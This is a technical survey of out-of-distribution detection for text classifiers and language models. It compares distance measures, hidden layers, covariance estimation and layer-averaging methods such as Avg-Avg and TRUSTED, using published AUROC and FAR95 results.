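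With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution dataset, RoBERTa without fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 1.000 on six of seven out-of-distribution datasets and 0.990 on the seventh, IMDB. Only IMDB has texts about as long as newsgroup posts, and both were truncated to at most 256 tokens. Length may therefore explain why the other six scores were slightly higher, but the IMDB score shows that the model's representations also capture other differences.

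Texts from another dataset can be hard to detect without fine-tuning. In their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues also tested SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model trained without labels. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, it missed no OOD texts before fine-tuning and 19.6% afterwards. With the short questions of TREC-10 as ID and only texts from other datasets as OOD, it missed 62.7% before fine-tuning and 2.7% afterwards.

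### Decoder models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, to fine-tune LLaMA-7B to write the name of the correct class. In the paper's LLaMA experiments, the detectors used the last token's vector from just below the output head.

In near-OOD detection, ID and OOD texts come from the same domain but have different classes. One test used half of the banking requests in CLINC150 as ID and the other half as OOD. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.896 to 0.958 for banking requests and from 0.895 to 0.980 for travel requests. LLaMA-65B reached 0.951 and 0.959 without fine-tuning, so a much larger model provided most of the same benefit.

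Unlike RoBERTa, LLaMA-7B detected texts from other datasets about as well after fine-tuning as before. Its AUROC went from 0.991 to 0.993 with SST-2 as ID and from 0.997 to 0.995 with 20 Newsgroups. The training method may explain this, because distance-based detection got worse when the researchers added a classifier to the model and trained that instead. They did not use IMDB as OOD for SST-2 because both are sentiment datasets, so their results don't cover the background shift on which fine-tuning harmed RoBERTa's detection most.

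Newer evidence is limited. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still relies on the LLaMA study for its account of fine-tuning and OOD detection in language models. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, a decoder family, without fine-tuning. They averaged the token vectors of a single layer (the penultimate one for Qwen3-4B) and used the label-free Mahalanobis distance.

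| Model | AUROC, CLINC150 | AUROC, SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Larger Qwen3 models did better on the out-of-scope requests, where the shift is mostly semantic. On SST, where the OOD texts come from other sources, BERT still outperformed them. Larger models do not always do better, however. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning did worse than RoBERTa-base on both kinds of shift.

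Barkley and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning can rival or beat methods that use it. However, the fine-tuned models in their CLINC150 comparisons were not trained on the 150 classes. In the 2022 study, a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on those classes reached 0.976, well above the 0.903 of the much larger Qwen3-4B. The RoBERTa detector also used class labels to compute its distances, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

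On SST, Xu and colleagues obtained only 0.817 by running a one-class SVM on mean-pooled vectors from the last layer. Mean-pooled BERT vectors reached 0.965 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the weak earlier result probably came from the scoring method rather than the lack of fine-tuning.

### Choosing a layer for each kind of shift

For encoders, these experiments support using a model without fine-tuning to detect background shifts and a fine-tuned model to detect semantic shifts. The evidence for using early layers for background shifts and late layers for semantic shifts is much less direct, because most of the experiments compared models at the top layer only.

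The argument for early layers is that fine-tuning barely changes them, so they should behave like the same layers of the original model. But the near-perfect results without fine-tuning came from the original model's last layer, and its early layers may not be as good. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors of the original model's last layer, then added those of the first. The miss rate fell from 56.4% to 47.5% on semantic shifts but only from 36.1% to 36.0% on background shifts, which is the reverse of what the rule predicts. The rule can therefore apply only to fine-tuned models, where the last layer has lost information that earlier layers still hold.

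Uppaal and colleagues directly compared two depths in a fine-tuned model. They also computed distances from the output of the dense layer that begins the classification head, one step closer to the class scores. With ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by 0.008 to 0.018 on all eight pairs of different datasets. On the held-out News Category classes, it stayed at 0.887. The drop fits the rule, but the differences are small and come mostly from single training runs, and the comparison covers only one step at the top of the model.

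A proper test would measure detection at every layer for each kind of shift, before and after fine-tuning, with texts matched for length. Without such a test, the last layer of the fine-tuned model is the best-supported choice for new classes from a familiar source. For background shifts, the evidence for using the original model is stronger than for any particular early layer of the fine-tuned one, although early layers need less extra computation because the classifier computes them anyway. Applying Merchant and colleagues' similarity measure to ID texts can show where fine-tuning begins to change the network, and so which layers have kept their original structure, but not which of them detects unfamiliar text best.

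## How the choice of distance changes the ranking of layers

Changing only the distance can change how performance varies across layers, because each distance responds to different features of the same vectors. As an example, the table compares English AUROCs from *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* for the last hidden layer and for the class scores that the classifier computes from it. IRW depth measures how centrally a vector lies among the training vectors.

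| Score | Last hidden layer | Class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Maximum cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| IRW depth | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Mahalanobis and cosine distance perform equally well at the last layer, but on the class scores Mahalanobis drops by 0.20 and cosine by only 0.07. IRW depth appears to do better on the class scores than at the last layer. This is uncertain, because the paper's separate results for nine English datasets average 0.76 for IRW depth at the last layer, which would put the last layer ahead.

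### Narrow cones and dominant coordinates

Transformer vectors are usually anisotropic, which means that they crowd into a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly in all directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which is 0 for isotropic vectors. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 at the last layer. In BERT, the second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than the last.

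Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. At layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates contributes 88% of the average cosine similarity. Removing five coordinates lowered the average to 0.25 or less at every layer of the four models they tested.

High similarities distort the ranking of texts only when a few coordinates also determine which vectors look close. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant coordinate and recomputed the similarities between pairs of tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explain in BERT, where 1 means that removing the coordinate made no difference.

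| BERT layer | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 0.391 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| 11 | 0.046 | 0.434 |
| 12 (last) | 0.213 | 0.990 |

One coordinate strongly affects cosine similarity from the lower layers upwards, but it affects Euclidean distance mainly at layers 10 and 11. The two measures behave very differently at the last layer. A coordinate with a large average and little spread would explain this. Euclidean distance subtracts one vector from the other, which cancels a constant, while cosine similarity keeps it.

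Suppose that all vectors share the value $c$ in one coordinate, and that $c$ is much larger than the lengths of the remaining parts $u'$ and $v'$. Then

$$\cos(u,v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u'-v'\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

Cosine similarity now ranks neighbours by the Euclidean distance between the remaining parts of the vectors, so it no longer ignores their length. A coordinate with a large spread is a bigger problem, because it can outweigh all the others in both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which carry little information about the topic.

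Standardising the coordinates can change which layer looks best under cosine similarity. Earlier work had found that cosine similarities from the last layers matched human ratings of word similarity poorly. Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean from the vectors and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. The later layers then matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. A layer study of OOD detection that relies on raw cosine similarity may underrate the last layers in the same way, although this result concerns only word similarity.

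### Why Mahalanobis distance is less affected

Because Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its spread in the training texts, no invertible linear change to the vectors affects it. Multiplying them all by a matrix $A$ turns the covariance $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and $A$ cancels:

$$(Az-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Standardising the coordinates and then using Euclidean distance gives a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. A rogue dimension that is a thousand times too large then has no more influence than any other. This method takes little computation, but it misses texts with an unusual combination of ordinary values.

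Rescaling also gives more weight to directions along which the training texts hardly vary. Podolskiy and colleagues found that this matters in a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. On CLINC150, the supported requests clustered tightly around 150 nearly perpendicular class centres, so they lay close to a subspace of about 150 dimensions. Out-of-scope requests stood out in the principal components after the 150th, in order of decreasing variance. Euclidean distance gives those components little weight, which helps explain why it did much worse than every version of the Mahalanobis distance the researchers tried.

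They saw no such pattern in RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The advantage of Mahalanobis over Euclidean distance should therefore be largest in the upper layers of a fine-tuned classifier, where the classes are most compact. Elsewhere it can be tiny, as when Xu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on film reviews without fine-tuning it.

Cosine similarity also does well in some decoders. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the Mahalanobis distance's in all 16 tests of LLaMA models without fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the models' vectors being isotropic, unlike BERT's. But both distances had AUROCs of 0.99 or more in half of the tests, which left almost no room for a difference. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also reports anisotropy in character-based language models and in image and audio transformers,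 so the way BERT handles words can't be the only cause. Measuring the average cosine similarity at the chosen layer would show whether a particular model's vectors are isotropic, and it requires only ID texts.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so for 768 dimensions it has 295,296 separate values to estimate. If $N$ training texts fall into $C$ classes, the covariance matrix shared by all classes has a rank of at most $N-C$, because fitting each class mean uses one degree of freedom. The matrix has no inverse if $N-C$ is smaller than the number of dimensions $D$.

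An inverse can exist and still be poor. Suppose that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and that each class has $n$ training texts. The expected squared distance of a fresh ID text from its own class mean is then

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = D\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{N}{N-C-D-1},$$

whereas the training texts average exactly $D$. With 1,000 texts in two classes and 768 dimensions, fresh texts average about 3,360 and training texts 768. With CLINC150's 15,000 texts the excess is only 8%, but it rises to 41% for a decoder with 4,096 dimensions.

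In practice, the estimated covariance makes some directions look much less variable than they are, and its inverse gives them far too much weight. An error that was the same in every direction would not change the ranking of texts, and setting the threshold on held-out texts would correct for it. The uneven error can hurt detection more at one layer than at another, so differences between layers measured on a small dataset partly reflect how easily each layer's covariance can be estimated.

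Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class makes the problem much worse. Even 20 Newsgroups has only about 753 training texts per class, fewer than BERT's 768 dimensions. Unequal class sizes also bias the distances. By the same formula, distances for new texts are inflated more than fourfold in a class with 1,000 training texts, and by about 18% in a class with 5,000. Ordinary texts from small classes would then cause most of the false alarms.

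Dropping the class labels reduces the amount of data needed. When Podolskiy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of CLINC150, the results of the label-free distance worsened least. This is consistent with the formula. With a tenth of the data and 768 dimensions, the expected distance of a new text is 2.8 times the training average with 150 class means, and 2.1 times with a single mean. With all the data, the versions performed similarly. One likely reason is that the components after the 150th, where the out-of-scope requests stood out, hardly depend on which class mean the distance uses.

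In the extreme case of one training text per class, each vector equals its class mean, so the shared covariance matrix is zero. In the LLaMA study, fine-tuning on one SST-2 text per class gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.954 for cosine similarity. If the Mahalanobis distance was computed with the pseudo-inverse of the zero matrix, which is also zero, every text would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

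A pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training texts don't vary. With Zhou and colleagues' smallest validation set and 1,024 dimensions, it must have left out at least 479 directions, and an unfamiliar text could differ from the training texts in exactly those directions.

Shrinkage keeps them. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I .$$

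Any $\alpha$ above zero makes the matrix invertible. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's method uses the training vectors to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, so it needs no OOD texts.

Detection can still be poor when the error in the matrix is small. Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has a variance of 0.001. Shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.01$ reduces the weight of that direction from 1,000 to 91. This helps if the tiny variance is an estimation error, but it hurts if unfamiliar texts stand out in that direction, as they did in the fine-tuned RoBERTa. With enough training texts, a shared matrix with little or no shrinkage is therefore a reasonable choice for the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier.

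### Scaling the vectors first

Another remedy, from research on images, is to divide every vector by its length before fitting the class means and the shared covariance (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). In many image classifiers, vector lengths vary far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance. In one classifier, longer vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short vectors went undetected.

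Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, scaling vectors to length 1 lowered the average share of OOD images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. It helped all but three models, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of fairly even length. The nearest-neighbour method uses the same scaling but missed 48.9%, so the covariance still added useful information after scaling.

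Müller and Hein did not test text models. Scaling vectors to unit length will probably change little for the CLS vectors of BERT and RoBERTa, whose lengths are already roughly constant. In Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, the lengths of the class centres varied by less than 2%. Scaling could matter more for the intermediate layers of decoders such as LLaMA, which normalise the input to each part of a layer but not the hidden state that passes between layers. In these layers, however, a single massive activation can determine the length of the whole vector. Dividing by that length would spread the distortion to every coordinate, so the affected tokens should be left out before pooling.

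Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a study first released in October 2025, make the amount of scaling adjustable:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}} .$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the vectors unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta=0.5$, vectors of lengths 16 and 100 shrink to lengths 4 and 10, which reduces the difference without removing it. The best $\beta$ varied between image models.

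To choose $\beta$ without OOD images, the researchers multiply two measurements of the ID vectors. The first is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary around a typical point. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. A lower product was associated with better detection, and choosing $\beta$ this way typically beat both fixed settings.

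The study also helps explain why a layer can suit one distance and not another. Performance with the label-free distance followed the overall shape of the data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the label-free distance from the class-wise one, depended more on the spread within classes. For some models, good detection required most directions, while one model did best with mainly low-variance directions. Janiak and colleagues compared image models rather than layers of a text model, but two layers can differ in the same properties. Their product could be computed at every layer from labelled ID texts, though it is untested as a way to choose a good layer for text.

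*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) extends the Mahalanobis++ score, which uses only the distance to the nearest class, by adding the variance of the distances to all classes. Kim and Yoon observed that a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, whereas an unfamiliar image has more even distances. This addition improved detection on three image benchmarks. A sentiment classifier with two classes would have only two distances for computing the variance.

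### Storage and computing cost

A covariance matrix for $D$ dimensions takes $4D^2$ bytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. Nearest-neighbour search stores all $N$ training vectors, which takes $4ND$ bytes. The vectors therefore take more space whenever there are more training texts than dimensions, and a usable covariance estimate requires at least that many texts.

| What the detector stores | 768 dimensions, one layer | 768 dimensions, 12 layers | 4,096 dimensions, 32 layers |
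|---|---|---|---|
| Shared covariance | 2.4 MB | 28 MB | 2.1 GB |
| One covariance per class, 150 classes | 354 MB | 4.2 GB | 322 GB |
| All vectors, CLINC150 (15,000 texts) | 46 MB | 553 MB | 7.9 GB |
| All vectors, SST-2 (67,349 texts) | 207 MB | 2.5 GB | 35 GB |

The class-wise distance also needs the class means, which add about 0.5 MB per layer for 150 classes at 768 dimensions. Storing only the variance of each coordinate would take 3 KB per layer but would ignore correlations between coordinates.

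Computing time is rarely an obstacle for a BERT-sized model. For the Mahalanobis distance, the detector can rescale the class means in advance, so each new text needs one matrix multiplication and 150 Euclidean distances, one to each class mean. This takes about 0.7 million multiplications per layer, or 8.5 million for all 12 layers, while BERT's layers need about 85 million per token. An exhaustive nearest-neighbour search at all 12 layers takes about 138 million multiplications for CLINC150 and about 620 million for SST-2, roughly as many as running BERT on seven more tokens. The search needs more computation with every training text added, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs more only if the number of classes grows.

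## Averaging and mixing hidden states from several layers

A detector that fits a separate Mahalanobis distance at each of BERT's 12 layers has to store 12 covariance matrices. It needs only one if it combines the layers first. All layers of a BERT-type model produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, so the detector can average a text's pooled vectors. With $z^{(\ell)}$ for the pooled vector at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the number of layers, the averaged vector is

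$$\bar z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z^{(\ell)} .$$

The detector computes $\bar z$ for every training text, fits the means and covariance to these averages, and scores each new text using its own $\bar z$.

An average makes sense only if a coordinate has roughly the same meaning at different layers. Transformers come close to this because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. If $h_0$ is the vector that enters the first layer and $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$, the average of a token's hidden states is

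$$\bar h = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{L-k+1}{L}\,u_k .$$

Averaging the hidden states of all layers in a 12-layer model gives the first layer's update full weight and the last layer's update a weight of only 1/12. It therefore gives less weight to the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. These weights are only approximate for BERT, which also rescales the vector after each update.

### What the average loses

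In the first example of the Mahalanobis distance, the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, so the texts at (2, 2) and (1, −1) had squared distances of about 4.2 and 20. If the coordinates record the same feature at two layers, the average of the two values has a variance of 0.95 over the ID texts. The first text has an average of 2, so its squared distance is still 4/0.95 ≈ 4.2. The second text has an average of 0, so its squared distance drops from 20 to 0 and the anomaly is lost.

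Averaging removes differences between layers, but much of what it removes is ordinary variation. Concatenating 12 layers of 768 dimensions gives a joint vector of 9,216 dimensions, while their average has only 768. If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance of an ordinary text has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$ in $D$ dimensions, which is 136 for the joint vector and 39 for the average. An anomaly that adds 100 to the squared distance both before and after averaging therefore raises the score by 0.7 standard deviations in the joint vector and 2.6 in the average.

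Averaging can also beat a single layer because it smooths out variation specific to each layer. If an unfamiliar text deviates by one standard deviation at each of 12 layers, its average deviates by 3.5 standard deviations when the layers vary independently, but by only 1.05 when every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of their updates, so smoothing alone probably brings a modest gain. In a fine-tuned classifier, the average also benefits from features that the last layer has lost.

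### Layers with larger vectors

A plain average gives more influence to layers whose vectors vary more. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at one layer and 10 at another, and the two vary independently. Their average has a standard deviation of about 5. A text five standard deviations from the mean at the first layer is only about 0.5 standard deviations away in the average, while a text equally unusual at the second layer is still about 5 away. Mahalanobis distance can't correct this, because it rescales the vectors only after the layers are mixed. Large constant values also matter with cosine similarity.

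BERT and RoBERTa keep their hidden states at a roughly constant length, so no layer should dominate the average. In decoders such as LLaMA, updates accumulate without rescaling between layers, and a few massive activations can outweigh all other values. A detector could scale each layer's vector to length 1 before averaging, as Müller and Hein do at a single layer, or divide it by that layer's typical spread over the ID texts. The main experiments on layer averaging for text used only encoders, so the effect of either correction on OOD detection in decoders is unknown.

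### Avg-Avg

In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed Avg-Avg, which averages hidden states over all tokens and layers, leaving out the token embeddings below the first layer. It otherwise follows the default recipe of ordinary fine-tuning and a Mahalanobis distance. They tested it on the RoBERTa classifiers from their comparison of CLS and mean pooling. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks and included image captions, sentences for translation and sentence pairs.

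The table gives FAR95, here the percentage of OOD texts missed, and the mean AUROC over the four datasets.

| Token pooling | Layers | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | Last | 48.82 | 2.86 | 2.25 | 15.75 | 17.42 | 0.9674 |
| Mean | Last | 41.24 | 1.09 | 2.88 | 14.07 | 14.82 | 0.9704 |
| CLS | All | 34.73 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 15.67 | 13.26 | 0.9738 |
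| Mean | All | 10.67 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 3.12 | 0.9925 |

Averaging over tokens alone lowers the mean FAR95 by 2.6 points, and averaging over layers alone lowers it by 4.2. Doing both lowers it by 14.3, about twice the sum of the separate reductions. The probing results had the same pattern.

Two thirds of the total improvement comes from SST-2, where differences in text length may again explain part of the gain.

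Avg-Avg also beat a method that takes more computation, in which Zhou and colleagues added a contrastive loss to fine-tuning to separate the classes more clearly. When Chen and colleagues reran the better version of that method, it missed 12.45% of OOD texts on average. It beat Avg-Avg only on IMDB, where it missed 0.15% and Avg-Avg missed 0.21%.

The improvement held for every encoder they tried. The table gives the mean AUROC over the same four ID datasets.

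| Encoder | Last-layer CLS | Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 0.937 | 0.983 |
| DistilRoBERTa-base | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| BERT-base | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.968 | 0.992 |

BERT gained the least, and its AUROC on TREC-10 fell by 0.0045. Avg-Avg also helped three sentence-embedding models after fine-tuning, lowering their average FAR95 from 13.4–17.3% with their usual pooling to 2.2–3.3%.

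### How many layers to average

Averaging only the first and last layers gives much of the benefit of averaging all of them. In an exploratory test with SST-2 as ID and 20 Newsgroups as OOD, the AUROC with mean pooling was 0.932 for the last layer alone, 0.987 for the first and last together, and 0.9999 for all 12. These datasets are easy to tell apart because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the film reviews.

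Chen and colleagues also searched for the best set of layers, using six OOD datasets and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2. For each number of layers, they reported the highest AUROC that any combination reached on the test data. This AUROC rose up to about four layers, then stayed fairly stable. It peaked at seven layers, only 0.3% above the result for all 12.

Even that small lead is probably overstated, because the search picked the best of 792 seven-layer sets on the test data. A user without OOD texts therefore loses little by averaging every layer, at least for this model. The results include only the best combination of each size, so they don't show that every set of four layers would work well enough.

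### TRUSTED and integrated rank-weighted depth

Colombo and colleagues also average the layers, but they replace the Mahalanobis distance with IRW depth. Their detector, TRUSTED, compares the averaged vector of a new text with those of the training texts that the classifier assigns to the same class. A low depth means the text is probably OOD.

To compute the depth, let $u_1, \dots, u_K$ be random directions, and let $p_k$ be the share of training vectors whose projection onto $u_k$ is no larger than that of the new vector $z$. Then

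$$D_{\text{IRW}}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(p_k,\; 1-p_k).$$

For example, suppose there are four training vectors, (2, 1), (−1, 2), (−2, −1) and (1, −2), and depth is measured along one horizontal and one vertical direction. A text at (0, 0) has two training vectors on each side in both directions, so its depth is 0.5, the maximum. A text at (3, 0) scores 0 horizontally, because it lies beyond all the training vectors, and 0.5 vertically, because it lies in the middle of them. Its depth is the average, 0.25. Texts at (3, 3) and (30, 30) both have a depth of 0, because they lie beyond all the training vectors in both directions.

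Because IRW depth uses ranks instead of distances, a few extreme training vectors have little influence on it. But texts that lie outside the training cloud in every direction all get the same score, no matter how far away they are. IRW depth assumes no particular distribution and needs no inverse covariance matrix. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of directions, training texts and dimensions.

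Unlike Mahalanobis distance, a score based on ranks along random directions doesn't rescale each direction by its variance. A random direction mixes all the coordinates, so those with the largest spread largely determine the ranks, and a deviation in a direction where the training texts hardly vary is easy to miss. This may be a handicap at the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, where Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope requests stood out in these low-variance directions.

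### The TRUSTED experiments

Colombo and colleagues argue that results from a single trained model are unreliable, because a detector's performance changes with the random seed and with when training stops. Their experiments cover about 51,000 configurations of models, seeds, checkpoints and datasets. The main averages cover 1,440 of these, which combine three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), four ID datasets, eight OOD datasets, three seeds and five checkpoints from each training run. These 1,440 configurations come from only 36 training runs, so they are not independent trials.

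The next table shows how the choice of layers affected each score. FPR95 is here the percentage of ordinary texts flagged.

| Vectors used | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | IRW AUROC | IRW FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.938 | 19.8 | 0.926 | 37.8 |
| Class scores | 0.717 | 62.6 | 0.824 | 68.5 |
| All hidden layers, joined end to end | 0.904 | 28.9 | 0.961 | 19.1 |
| All hidden layers, averaged | 0.812 | 40.2 | 0.970 | 15.4 |

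TRUSTED is the combination in the last row, with an AUROC of 0.970. IRW depth was worse than Mahalanobis distance at the last layer, so its advantage depends on using several layers. TRUSTED's largest gains over last-layer Mahalanobis distance were on SST-2 (0.938 against 0.863) and IMDB (0.986 against 0.933). It did worse on TREC-10 (0.976 against 0.990), where it flagged 12.2% of ordinary questions, compared with 4.4% for last-layer Mahalanobis distance.

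Longer fine-tuning made detection worse for almost every combination of encoder and method. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which overtook TRUSTED after about 10,000 training steps. On SST-2, that is fewer than five passes through the training data.

### Conflicting results with the Mahalanobis distance

In Colombo and colleagues' experiments, averaging the layers lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.938 to 0.812. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it raised the AUROC, whether they used the CLS token or the mean of the tokens. The two studies used the same four ID datasets and many of the same OOD texts.

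Colombo and colleagues' RoBERTa results also fell, from 0.917 to 0.828, so the encoder can't be the reason. They count SST-2 and IMDB as OOD relative to each other, unlike Chen and colleagues in their main test. But that should have favoured averaging, because Avg-Avg did far better than last-layer CLS when Chen and colleagues tested IMDB reviews against SST-2.

Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged vectors may depart too far from a Gaussian distribution, but Avg-Avg also assumes a Gaussian distribution and works well. A more specific difference is that the formula in the TRUSTED paper compares a text only with training texts of the predicted class, which implies a separate covariance matrix for each class. Chen and colleagues followed Podolskiy and colleagues' version of the distance, in which all classes share one matrix. 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10 have too few training texts per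 class to estimate separate matrices well.

A poor covariance estimate may not explain why averaging hurt. Joining 12 layers end to end gives 9,216 dimensions, so the covariance is much harder to estimate than for the average, yet the joined vectors scored 0.904 with the Mahalanobis distance, against 0.812 for the average. Separate results for each ID dataset would help to settle this. If averaging hurt only on 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, the covariance estimate would be the likely cause.

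For anyone who averages layers and uses the Mahalanobis distance, the sensible choice for now is the version that worked, with mean-pooled tokens and a shared covariance matrix. On RoBERTa, Avg-Avg has a higher average AUROC than TRUSTED (0.993 against 0.963), but the training schedules and OOD texts differ, so it is uncertain whether Avg-Avg is better.

Two other text studies found less benefit from averaging. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, averaging did not reliably beat the best single layer, and in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* its gain was small and inconsistent. The best single layer is a demanding standard because it is known only in hindsight. Xu and colleagues also used models without fine-tuning, in which the last layer has not yet lost the general features that averaging can restore. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* tested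 fine-tuned classifiers, so a lack of fine-tuning doesn't explain its small gain. Its use of a separate covariance matrix for each class may have limited the gain with the Mahalanobis distance.

### Weighted mixing

A plain average treats all layers as equally useful. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, instead calculate an importance weight $w_\ell$ for each layer of a pretrained transformer and compute one Mahalanobis distance on the mixture:

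$$z_w = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, z^{(\ell)} .$$

In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) describe the weights as based on variance. They also say that X-Mahalanobis sums a separate distance for each layer, which conflicts with Wei and colleagues' own description of mixing the vectors first.

Hossain and colleagues compared X-Mahalanobis with other methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a vision transformer. It reached an average AUROC of 0.943 over five OOD datasets, against 0.898 for Müller and Hein's single-layer method. The gain may not come entirely from mixing layers, because X-Mahalanobis was the only method in the comparison that fine-tuned the classifier.

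### Joining layers instead of averaging them

MM++, Hossain and colleagues' own method, keeps the differences between layers that averaging removes. It scales the vector from each chosen layer to length 1, joins the vectors end to end and fits one covariance matrix to the joined vectors. In the earlier example with two layers, this method would detect the text with the values 1 and −1. But for all 12 layers of a BERT-sized model, the matrix would take 340 MB, compared with 2.4 MB when the layers are averaged, and fitting it would require far more training texts. The main experiments therefore use only two layers and apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

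One of the two is always the last layer before the classification head. To choose the other, MM++ looks for the point where the ID vectors suddenly vary in fewer directions. At each layer it takes the eigenvalues of the covariance within classes, divides them by their sum to get shares $\bar\lambda_i$, and computes the entropy per dimension:

$$\rho_\ell = -\frac{1}{D_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{D_\ell}\bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i ,$$

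where $D_\ell$ is the number of dimensions at layer $\ell$. If four directions have equal variance, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, or 0.35 per dimension. If only two of the four vary, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or 0.17 per dimension. MM++ chooses the layer with the largest drop from the layer before it. The calculation needs class labels but no OOD examples.

Across 33 image models, MM++ had an average AUROC of 0.760 on new or altered images of familiar classes, compared with 0.735 for Müller and Hein's method. The second layer may not be the main reason for this improvement. In a test on artificially degraded photographs, the single-layer method reached 0.749, two layers with a pseudo-inverse reached 0.761, and two layers with shrinkage reached 0.844. Hossain and colleagues don't report shrinkage with the last layer alone in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the final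 gain requires two layers.

Adding a layer can also make some anomalies harder to detect. With one small vision transformer, MM++ raised the AUROC on degraded photographs from 0.752 to 0.893 but lowered it on images from outside the known classes, from 0.961 to 0.875 in one dataset. This loosely resembles Avg-Avg's results on text, where earlier layers helped mostly with background shifts, although they did not make semantic shifts harder to detect.

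### Choosing layers by entropy

Another way to choose layers without OOD examples is to look at the scores each layer gives to ID data. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. The method averages scores rather than hidden states, but its selection rule could in principle work for either.

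1. At each layer, compare the image's vector with the vectors of short descriptions of the known classes, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Turn the similarities into probabilities and keep the highest one as the layer's score.
3. For every candidate set of up to five layers, always including the last, average the scores of each ID image.
4. Sort the averaged scores into a histogram and compute its entropy.
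5. Use the set with the lowest entropy.

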